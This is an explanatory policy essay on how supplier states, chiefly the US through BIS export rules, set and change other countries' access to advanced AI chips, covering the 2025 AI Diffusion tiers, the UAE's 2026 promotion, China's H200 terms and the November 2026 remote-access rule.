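# Designing promotion criteria for states in an international compute access regime

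## What does it mean to promote a state to higher compute access?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a few companies, Nvidia above all, sell the best ones. A government that wants these chips in its country therefore depends on foreign suppliers and on the export rules of the states that regulate them. A compute access regime is a set of rules by which supplier states decide how much advanced compute other states may obtain, and on what terms. Supplier states promote a state by giving it better terms, such as a higher cap, a lighter review of applications or no need for a licence, and demote it by giving it worse ones.

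The United Arab Emirates is a recent example. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, moved the country from two groups that face extra restrictions over chemical, biological and missile technology to a favoured group called A:5. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), a note on the change by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the UAE had looked on paper like a serious risk for diversion, which is the unauthorised passing of controlled chips to a prohibited user or place after a lawful-looking sale. The note says the country now counts as a "trusted node" in the American supply chain.

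### Why one supplier can ration chips

States want advanced chips for commercial reasons and because AI may come to matter for military power. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (January 2025) described Gulf states eager for American computing power and Southeast Asian governments investing heavily in data centers full of Nvidia chips. These buyers had few other suppliers. US firms were by far the largest exporters of AI hardware, and China's Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center abroad with its own advanced chips. Carnegie added that American leverage may erode as China learns to make advanced chips at scale. If advanced chips stop being scarce, better access to them will no longer work as a reward.

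The United States rations access through licences. A licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient, and BIS grants or refuses it under the Export Administration Regulations. The statute behind those regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports from the United States and reexports from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore sends servers on to Indonesia. It also covers in-country transfers, in which the item stays in one foreign country but passes to a new user or a new use.

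Foreign-made goods can fall under the same law. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists the ways an item can be covered: US origin, export from the United States, more than a minimal share of US content (generally 25 percent), or being the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, the direct-product rule can cover an item that contains no American parts and never enters the United States, because American design software or an American-designed machine helped to make it. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so without this rule much of the world's supply could lie outside American control. BIS kept the worldwide scope for advanced computing items when it rewrote its controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's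 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The controls mainly target restricted countries, which are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The restrictions also depend on company ownership, so they cover a firm in Malaysia whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. By October 2023 BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted items, and it extended licence requirements to a list of countries that included Vietnam, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). After that, even a state that was not an adversary could face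 restrictions and so have a status to improve.

These rules are the national law of one supplier, the United States, and they apply worldwide. No treaty entitles a state to chips, and candidates have no vote on the criteria. BIS promoted the UAE through a final rule that took effect immediately, under a statutory exemption from the usual public notice and comment. A multilateral regime, in which several supplier states would agree on criteria and judge candidates together, has only been proposed.

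### Measuring compute

Any cap or threshold needs a unit. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), and Mondaq (2025) gives the legal formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so the formula multiplies by 2 to count both steps. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores.

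Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, peaks at about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Two published conversions give similar figures. The US rule of January 2025 set a country cap of 790 million TPP, which Carnegie translated as around 50,000 advanced chips, or 15,800 each. TechCrunch, which The Vanguard USA cites, equated 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 each. The strictest category of chip control starts at a TPP of 4,800 (lower for chips with high performance relative to their area), so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

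Aggregate TPP is the sum of TPP across many chips. It is convenient but crude, because it measures peak arithmetic performance and leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, for example, despite having considerably more memory. TPP also doesn't show whether a chip is in use.

### The terms that a promotion can change

The simplest term is a cap on quantity. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, sorted countries into three tiers. It would have capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP through 2027, or double that if the country reached an agreement with Washington. A cap limits the damage from a mistaken promotion, because a state that cheats can divert only what it has received.

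A supplier state can also drop the licence requirement, so that sellers can ship without applying. If the requirement stays, the outcome depends heavily on the presumption officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must overcome a default refusal. Under a presumption of approval, officials must find a reason to refuse, and case-by-case review has no default. A supplier state can change the presumption and keep the licence requirement. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted certain chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, while still requiring licences.

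These presumptions do not rank countries in a simple order. Under the US rule in force since 19 November 2026, transactions with countries in groups D:1 and D:4 have a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks, get case-by-case review, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. An importer in a D:4 country can therefore start from a better position than one in Singapore, even though group D:4 exists because of missile concerns.

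A supplier can replace a licence requirement with reporting duties, which are a milder burden. In those five countries, a recipient with an American parent needs no licence as long as the exporter files a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS then has a record of these exports but can't veto them.

A state's companies can also rent chips instead of owning them, through remote access, which means using chips in another country's data center over a network. A company that rents chips cannot smuggle them, and the provider can cut off its access, so a supplier might let a state's companies rent long before it trusts that state to guard a large stock of chips. But the user of rented chips may be anywhere. Carnegie reports that US officials worried about Chinese institutions doing their computing through cloud services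 in third countries. For years BIS had held that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The November 2026 rule departs from that view. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data center that gives companies from restricted countries more than 12 million aggregate TPP. It also treats a later switch to that use as an in-country transfer, so chips that arrived lawfully can later need a new authorisation. The statute may not give BIS this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would grant such authority, and that Congress has not passed it.

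### States, companies and shipments

A regime can approve a state, a company or a single shipment, and the UAE's promotion shows that a state's status alone may decide little about who can buy chips without a licence. Under the enforcement policy of the time, moving from group D:4 to A:5 would have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS wrote an exception to keep it. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lifts the requirement only for UAE government agencies and for companies on a list. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The list contains eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Anyone else has to apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation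 with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press reports that the UAE no longer needed licences at all.

A company can also be approved before its state is. The 2025 rule would have let a firm from a middle-tier country become a validated end user, approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The firm would have had to make security commitments that outsiders could verify, and its chips would not have counted toward the national cap.

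Approving each shipment separately gives the supplier the most control but takes the most time for everyone. G42 got its early Nvidia chips this way. Carnegie describes months of negotiation that ended with G42 selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and partnering with Microsoft. The Biden administration considered the outcome a success but thought the method was too slow to repeat for every country and deal.

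Although judging companies and shipments allows finer control, there is reason to judge states too, because some of what keeps chips in place is beyond any company's power. A data center operator can screen its customers and lock its doors, but it cannot inspect a port, prosecute a smuggler or compel a shell company to reveal its owner. State-level promotion is a judgement about those public functions. It is weak evidence about any one firm, since a well-run state can still host a crooked importer, and that is a fair argument for keeping company approval alongside it.

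### What makes a condition verifiable

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a mixture of reasons for promoting the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership and the country's commitment to preventing diversion, and notes that the UAE has reaffirmed its promises to invest in American AI infrastructure. The Federal Register text calls the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and mentions that BIS keeps an export control officer there, but it gives no number of inspections, seizures or prosecutions. Cambodia's change of status had even less to do with chips. It left group D:5 in February 2026 because the United States had lifted its arms embargo on the country, according to BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026).

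These may all be sound reasons of foreign policy. The trouble is that another government could not read them and work out what to do, and an outsider could not check whether the UAE had met them. A verifiable condition needs:

- an observable fact, such as the presence of a chip at an address
- a source for that fact other than the candidate
- a threshold that separates passing from failing
- a date by which, or a period over which, the fact must hold

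An invented criterion might read, "By 31 December 2027, visiting officials from a supplier state have found at least 95 percent of a random sample of imported chips at their declared addresses." The 95 percent threshold is debatable, but two honest inspectors with the same records would agree on whether a state had met it.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China sets conditions for transactions, not for states, but it contains examples of both good and weak criteria. Under the text in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. An auditor could compute that ratio from shipping records. Another condition is that the recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, which check who its customers are, who controls them and for whom they act. The rule states no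 test of rigour, so the recipient has to judge for itself whether its procedures qualify.

A condition can be easy to verify but only loosely related to its purpose. For example, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. A regulator could check this in a company register within minutes, but a change of corporate nationality is only indirect evidence that the chips will stay where they are.

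### Two ways to be wrong

A regime can err by promoting a state that proves unreliable or by holding back one that would have kept its commitments, and the two mistakes harm different people.

Chips or computing time reach companies, and perhaps armed forces, in restricted countries if an unreliable state gets better terms. This harms the supplier state and its allies, who may have had no say in the decision. Some of the harm also falls on honest importers nearby, because BIS has tended to respond to diversion with licence requirements for whole countries, as it did in 2023 and again in November 2026.

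When a reliable state is held back, its own companies are hurt first, because their data centers are delayed or smaller. Chip sellers also lose orders, and the supplier government loses goodwill. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported in May 2025 that the European Commission had objected to seeing EU members downgraded to "second-tier status", and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the 2025 rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI. Chipmakers argued that such countries would turn to China. Carnegie judged part of the industry's opposition self-serving, and US officials replied that China had no chips to spare. That reply described early 2025, and it becomes less convincing as China becomes able to export more advanced chips.

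Raising the bar for promotion means that fewer unsuitable states are promoted but more suitable ones are refused. Only better evidence about the candidate reduces both mistakes, which is the practical case for verifiable conditions. Wrongful refusals are also noticed sooner. A state that is refused complains the same week, usually backed by a chip company, whereas diverted chips may be discovered years later or never. Officials who respond to complaints will therefore tend to promote too early. Demotion only partly repairs the damage, since it can stop the next shipment but does not bring back chips that have already gone.

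## How did the 2025 AI Diffusion rule place states, and could they move up?

The Biden administration tried to use the AI Diffusion rule to replace slow bargaining over single companies, such as its talks with G42, with general terms for every country. BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, days before the president left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, whereas earlier rules had required one mainly for China and other countries of concern. BIS then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries, which produced the three tiers.

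### The three tiers

The top tier was a list of 18 partners. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company located in one of these places could buy chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also from the group or from the United States. It first had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Sellers had to send the certificate to BIS only for large buyers, those receiving 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s).

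The bottom tier consisted of the restricted countries, such as China and Russia. BIS kept its existing policy for them, a presumption of denial for license applications of any size, including those for their companies' branches abroad.

The middle tier had no list of its own and included every country not listed in the other two. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore therefore started on the same terms as Kenya and Peru.

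The tiers also determined who could hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. BIS controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from the top tier could keep such weights in secure data centers in most of the world, while license applications for companies from the middle tier faced a presumption of denial.

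### Why these 18?

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the countries on its list. Their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, and the countries had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Six pages later, when BIS justified the same list for model weights, it described the ecosystem as one that encourages uses with significant economic benefits and did not mention common security interests.

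Neither version sets out criteria that another state could try to meet. An outsider can find out whether a government has an export control law, but BIS did not say which measures counted or how well they had to work. It published no record of inspections, seizures or prosecutions for any of the 18. The second reason is even harder to check because it predicts that an ecosystem "will" encourage the right uses, which nobody can observe in advance.

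BIS also described no procedure for joining the list. It promised to review the caps each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it made no such promise about the list. If Poland or Switzerland wanted to become the nineteenth partner, its government could not learn from the rule what to change at home or when the United States would reconsider its case.

Even good enforcement might not have been enough for a state to move up. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release that accompanied the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the rule kept the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. A state with an excellent record against smuggling could therefore still have failed to qualify because it was not a close ally.

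### The routes open to the middle tier

BIS set its limits in TPP. The table converts them at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s | Period | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer | 1,700 | Each calendar year | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country | 50,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | Up to 100,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total | Yes |
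| Approved national company | 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Quarterly steps through 2026, then one limit for 2027 | No |

Buyers needed no licence for small orders. The buyer certified that its total purchases from all sellers were within the annual limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of exporting. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor. But BIS didn't limit the number of buyers, so thirty unrelated companies in one country could have imported as much in one year as the country cap allowed in three years. Each company would still have had far too few chips to train a leading model.

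For ordinary licences, BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. The regulatory text counts licensed chips cumulatively from 2025, although one sentence in the preamble describes a calendar-year count. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The cap limited installed chips, so chips that an importer had lost, broken, moved or resold no longer counted. This makes sense for worn-out hardware, but it also means an importer could fraudulently report diverted chips as lost and apply to replace them. BIS would have needed evidence of what had happened to the missing chips, which licence records do not provide.

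The largest allowances went to approved companies. BIS split its existing programme for validated end users with data centers into two kinds. A *national* validated end user could build in one named country and needed separate approval for each additional one. Its limit rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of that year and 270,000 at the end of 2026. BIS forecast the size of the clusters needed to train the most advanced models and set the limits about 12 months behind that forecast, a gap that a company's good conduct could not change.

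The other kind, a *universal* validated end user, could build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier under a single approval. Only companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power within the top tier and the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, so the rule ranked even the closest allies below the United States.

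### What a government had to promise for a doubled cap

A middle-tier government could ask for up to twice the standard cap if it promised Washington that it would protect advanced chips in a way that suited American national security interests. BIS did not say what such a commitment had to contain. It didn't ask for a minimum number of customs inspectors, a law against unlicensed reexports or a right for American officials to carry out end-use checks, though negotiators might have asked for any of these in private.

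The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, and the US government would decide whether the assurances were "appropriate". BIS would then add the country to a second list, printed below the list of partners. A chip seller could also prompt the talks by stating in a licence application that it wanted to exceed the cap and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact.

A country on the second list could have imported more chips, but its status would otherwise have been the same. Its importers would still have needed licences for anything beyond small orders, and BIS would still have refused applications once the country reached the higher cap. Its companies could not have become universal validated end users, and they would still have faced a presumption of denial for the most advanced model weights. The cap could have at most doubled, so a government could have given its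 assurances and received a smaller increase. BIS described no way to move from the second list to the first.

A country in the bottom tier could move to the middle tier without promising anything about chips. It only had to leave the group of arms-embargoed countries, and it would then automatically qualify. Under the 2025 rule, Cambodia's exit from that group in February 2026 would have been enough to give it the same cap as Poland.

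### A company's status and its state's

An imaginary cloud company headquartered in Warsaw could import 1,700 H100s a year as small orders. To import 10,000, it would have to apply for a licence, and the purchase would use up a fifth of Poland's cap. If BIS then approved the company as a national validated end user, it would no longer have to apply for licences and would get its own allocation, separate from Poland's, according to BIS's FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By the end of 2026 it could have 270,000 H100s in Poland, more than five times what the rest of the country could import under ordinary licences.

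Poland has not moved up in this example. Other Polish companies still share the same cap, and the approved company still faces some restrictions because it is Polish. If it builds a data center in Germany, it needs a licence or a second approval for anything beyond small orders, whereas a German competitor needs neither. An American cloud company could build in Warsaw under its universal approval without using any of Poland's cap. A middle-tier state could therefore host a great deal of computing power, much of it under foreign control.

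A company could not move up entirely on its own. Under the guidelines for validated end users, a national company from the middle tier was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, even if the company's own controls were perfect. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status. Another passage of the rule provides only that the United States "may" seek assurances before approving a company. BIS never had to settle which reading applied, and it did not say whether the arrangement was the same one that doubled a country's cap.

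BIS was far more specific about what it wanted from companies than from states. An approved company had to account for the chips at each of its facilities twice a year, keep its records for five years and let American officials inspect them. It had to report ownership stakes held from restricted countries, except very small stakes in companies listed on a top-tier stock exchange. A national company also had to explain how it could show that its chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay can reveal that a chip is not where its owner claims. BIS also set detailed security requirements for the buildings.

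Most of these conditions are verifiable, so BIS knew how to write conditions that could be checked. It could also have asked governments for an annual count of inspections or a register of imported chips, but it left states' commitments to diplomacy.

### The dispute over the list

The countries outside the top tier strongly opposed the rule, according to ABC News. The European Commission had particular reason to object, since the top tier included only ten of the EU's 27 members. A German firm would have needed an American licence to send servers to a customer in Poland, even though both countries are in the European single market, unless the order was small or the customer had approved status. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said EU countries cooperated closely with the United States on security and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

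BIS had tried to answer this kind of complaint in the preamble, arguing that some risk of diversion remains even when the buyer has been vetted and the destination is an ally with robust export controls. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and a worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where chips were going. This is a reasonable case for asking Polish importers to apply for licences, but it doesn't explain why German importers were exempt, because a smuggler's front company in Germany can also conceal who owns it. BIS wrote that the degree of risk varies between destinations, but it never showed how it had measured the variation.

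The middle tier was also very broad. Poland and Singapore got identical terms in January 2025, but in November 2026 BIS named Singapore, and not Poland, among five countries with a higher risk of diversion. If BIS already thought in 2025 that the two differed, their shared tier didn't reflect it. If BIS formed that view later, the rule had no published measure by which Singapore's record could have lowered its rank.

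Chip companies objected mainly to lost sales and paperwork. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports that industry leaders and allied governments thought the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation. The drafters expected only about 800 additional filings, published three years of limits so that companies could plan, and exempted small orders and chip manufacturing. These points reasonably answer the objection about paperwork, but they barely address lost sales, because BIS would have refused outright any sale to a customer in a country that had reached its cap.

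The companies warned that excluded countries would turn to Chinese chips, and the officials replied that China had none to spare, but both claims were predictions. The Trump administration apparently thought that some customers might buy Chinese chips. In the same week that it abandoned the rule, BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably made or developed them in violation of US controls.

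A more basic objection is that the rule would have kept most countries away from the frontier of AI, however reliable they proved to be. The drafters did not deny this, but argued that the country cap still allowed middle-tier countries to develop any model short of the frontier, and that the rule placed no new restrictions on using the most advanced models over a network. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could have used the best American system on the day of its release. That is a good answer for a government that mainly wants the benefits of AI, but it will not satisfy one that wants to build frontier systems itself or fears losing access in a political dispute.

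BIS eventually accepted part of the critics' case. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the bureau, now under President Trump, cited tensions with "second-tier" trading partners and the burden on industry as reasons for dropping the rule. The change of administration helped these countries more than any measure they had taken against diversion.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

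According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS also promised a formal notice and a replacement rule.

The formal notice took 18 months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to determine whether the press release announcing the decision was itself legally a rule, as Pillsbury reports. BIS sent the White House a rule for review in February 2026, after describing the project as rescinding parts of the framework. It withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

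In the meantime the AI Diffusion rule's text stayed in the regulations, which cast doubt on an earlier control. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of companies from restricted countries. The AI Diffusion rule narrowed that provision to less powerful chips, because its new worldwide requirement already covered the most powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a reader of the regulations could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the most powerful chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A regime that changes a state's terms should cancel the old text at the same time, or exporters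 will not know which terms apply.

The November 2026 rule rescinded the framework, effective 19 November. In the rule, BIS wrote that the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA.

For this reason the rule provides almost no evidence about how states respond to an offer of better access. The list of countries with a doubled cap was empty in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), updated in late January 2025. It was still empty in CustomsMobile's copy, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), last checked on 28 July. Governments had only four months to negotiate before BIS abandoned the rule, and for nearly all of that time a new president who might cancel it was in office, so the empty list doesn't show that they did not want the offer. We also don't know whether the caps would have reduced smuggling, whether any country would have hired more customs inspectors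 to get more chips, or whether the harms that critics predicted would have occurred.

The rule's text and the reactions to it are better evidence, because neither depends on enforcement. Governments objected to their rank before they had lost any chips because of it, so a supplier should expect complaints as soon as it publishes any ranking. The 2025 rule contained no test that an unhappy government could pass to move up, so the government could do little except complain. Poland would still have protested if there had been a published test, but BIS could have pointed to the condition that Poland had yet to meet.

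## What must a state do for better access under US policy today?

Most states need to do nothing. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion rule in November 2026, it also dropped the worldwide licence requirement, and buyers now need licences for advanced chips in only about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Poland, which is not one of them, formally went from a cap of about 50,000 chips to no cap, for reasons unrelated to its record on smuggling.

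Regardless of destination, a buyer needs a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, or if the chips are going to a data center that gives companies from those countries more than a set amount of computing power. For other buyers, the terms depend on the destination. The table combines what Legal 500, A&O Shearman and National Law Review report about the current rules.

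| Destination | Does a buyer need a licence? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Poland | No | Not applicable |
| UAE | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and all end users | Presumption of approval |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not also in a favoured group | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent | Case by case |
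| Restricted countries | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some less powerful chips going to China and Macau |

The United States has not published a general account of what a government in one of the lower rows must do to move up. The UAE negotiated better terms. The five countries that BIS listed in November know which subjects it will consider when their companies apply, but not what standard they have to reach.

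### The UAE's bargain

The United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. The UAE's commitments under it include "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to a July 2026 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Press reports have put the match at one dollar invested in the United States for every dollar the UAE spends on AI infrastructure at home, but the press release gives no ratio.

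Even with a ratio, an auditor would need to know what counts as an investment. Suppose the UAE spends $10 billion on a data center in Abu Dhabi. A one-to-one ratio might require it to spend $10 billion on new construction in Texas, or might let it buy $10 billion of shares in a company that already owns American data centers. The share purchase would add no computing power to the United States. The auditor would also need a deadline, since a government could import its chips this year and promise the matching money for the next decade.

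The UAE brought security cooperation to the deal as well as money. BIS began its explanation in the Federal Register with decades of cooperation against Iran and its regional proxies. It then said that the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and that the UAE had played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, a US military operation. BIS also addressed diversion, writing that the two governments had long worked together on the UAE's own measures to protect technology, and that BIS officials work with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

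In return, the UAE got better terms for a wide range of goods. Its government and approved companies can now receive certain military items, commercial satellites and oil and gas equipment without individual licences, and BIS lifted some restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes. BIS estimated that the change would save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, but that figure probably understates the promotion's value because one application can cover thousands of chips.

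BIS approved the buyers of AI chips by name. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the American ones as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati company that is not on the list.

Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them to the list by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS will assess each request against US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record". This is the part of the UAE's deal most clearly connected to diversion, but it is vague. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the process as "newly-established, but undefined". A company can guess that a clean record will help, but it cannot tell how many years of records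 BIS wants to see or whether one past violation would rule it out.

Another government would find the UAE's example hard to copy because it can see everything the UAE offered and received, but not which offers were necessary. Perhaps the defence partnership would have been enough without the investment. A small state with honest customs officers but no sovereign wealth fund or military ties to Washington can't tell from this case whether it has any chance of better access.

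Saudi Arabia has bargained for chips too. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain and the UAE's G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. This promoted only those two companies, so other Saudi firms gained no better access to chips.

The United States considered turning such bargains into a general scheme. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that tied conditions to order size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. The idea has some appeal, since 500 missing chips matter much less than 200,000, and a government could have known in advance which of its importers' orders would trigger heavier conditions. But a smuggler could have stayed under a threshold by splitting a large purchase among several front companies, so BIS would have had to find out which buyers were connected.

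The draft did not become the current policy. BIS withdrew a replacement for the AI Diffusion rule from White House review in March, though that text may have differed from the draft. In the November rule, the licence requirement for the five listed countries depends on the destination and the buyer's parent company, not on the size of the order.

### How China got better terms without a promotion

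China's access widened in January 2026 even though it remained in group D:5 with the other restricted countries. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Under a rule that followed on 15 January, BIS would consider applications for these chips case by case. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's newest products.

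The conditions apply to the seller, the product and the recipient. As the rule's text in the Federal Register sets out, the exporter has to certify that:

- there is enough supply of the chip in the United States
- making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
- the recipient has shown that its security procedures are sufficient
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips to verify their performance

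The recipient's security procedures directly address diversion. Pillsbury reports that they include physical protection of the chips and customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching them over a network. The laboratory test is instead meant to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims. No company from a restricted country may control the laboratory, and it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

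The two conditions about supply protect American buyers, and so does the limit on shipments to China, which caps them at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. If shipments to American customers doubled, the limit for China would double too, even if some of the chips already in China had gone missing. The Computer & Internet Lawyer notes that chips entering the United States for the required testing would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, so the American government would collect money on chips made in Taiwan for a customer in China.

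A supplier that does not trust the receiving state can reasonably put conditions on shipments. If a regulator can't rely on the local authorities, it has to rely on the seller, the recipient and the laboratory. But these conditions give the Chinese government no reason to enforce anything, because nothing it does to prevent diversion would change how BIS reviews the next application.

The result is awkward for states that cooperate. BIS now reviews H200 sales to both Singaporean and Chinese companies case by case. Sales to Chinese companies have to meet many more conditions, and BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips to China. But a Singaporean official could fairly point out that the US eased its terms for China in the same year it tightened them for Singapore.

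### The five countries that BIS listed in November

BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule demoted Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where most buyers had not previously needed licences for advanced chips. A&O Shearman reports that shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

BIS described its reason in two ways, neither of which gives a government a number to aim for. In the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it wrote that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it called the risk "unacceptable". To show that a risk is higher than normal, BIS would need a normal level to compare it with, such as the share of chips that go missing in an average importing country. Whether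 a risk is unacceptable depends on how much diversion the United States will tolerate. A country could halve its losses and still be an unacceptable risk, or it could return to normal risk only because other countries got worse.

It is also unclear whom a listed government has to convince. WilmerHale notes that BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS will handle the licence applications, but officials elsewhere may have more influence over the list.

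#### What the listing changes for companies

A Singaporean cloud company that wants to put 5,000 advanced chips in a Malaysian data center needs a licence, and BIS will review its application case by case. An American competitor building there needs no licence if its supplier files monthly reports. If the Singaporean company built in Abu Dhabi instead, it would still need a licence, but BIS would presume approval, giving it a better chance there than in Singapore.

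An American company that isn't on BIS's list for the UAE has to apply for a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list, even though it would be exempt in Singapore.

The exemption has a practical justification, since American authorities can investigate a company headquartered in the United States and punish it if its Malaysian branch loses its chips, which is much harder to do with a Malaysian firm. But WilmerHale points out that the rule's new control on remote access has no exception for data centers run by American companies. BIS evidently thought that an American parent was enough protection against smuggling, but not against renting computing power to the wrong customers.

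A demotion therefore falls mainly on the host state's own companies and other non-American companies there. The country could keep hosting a large amount of computing power while its own cloud companies wait for licences.

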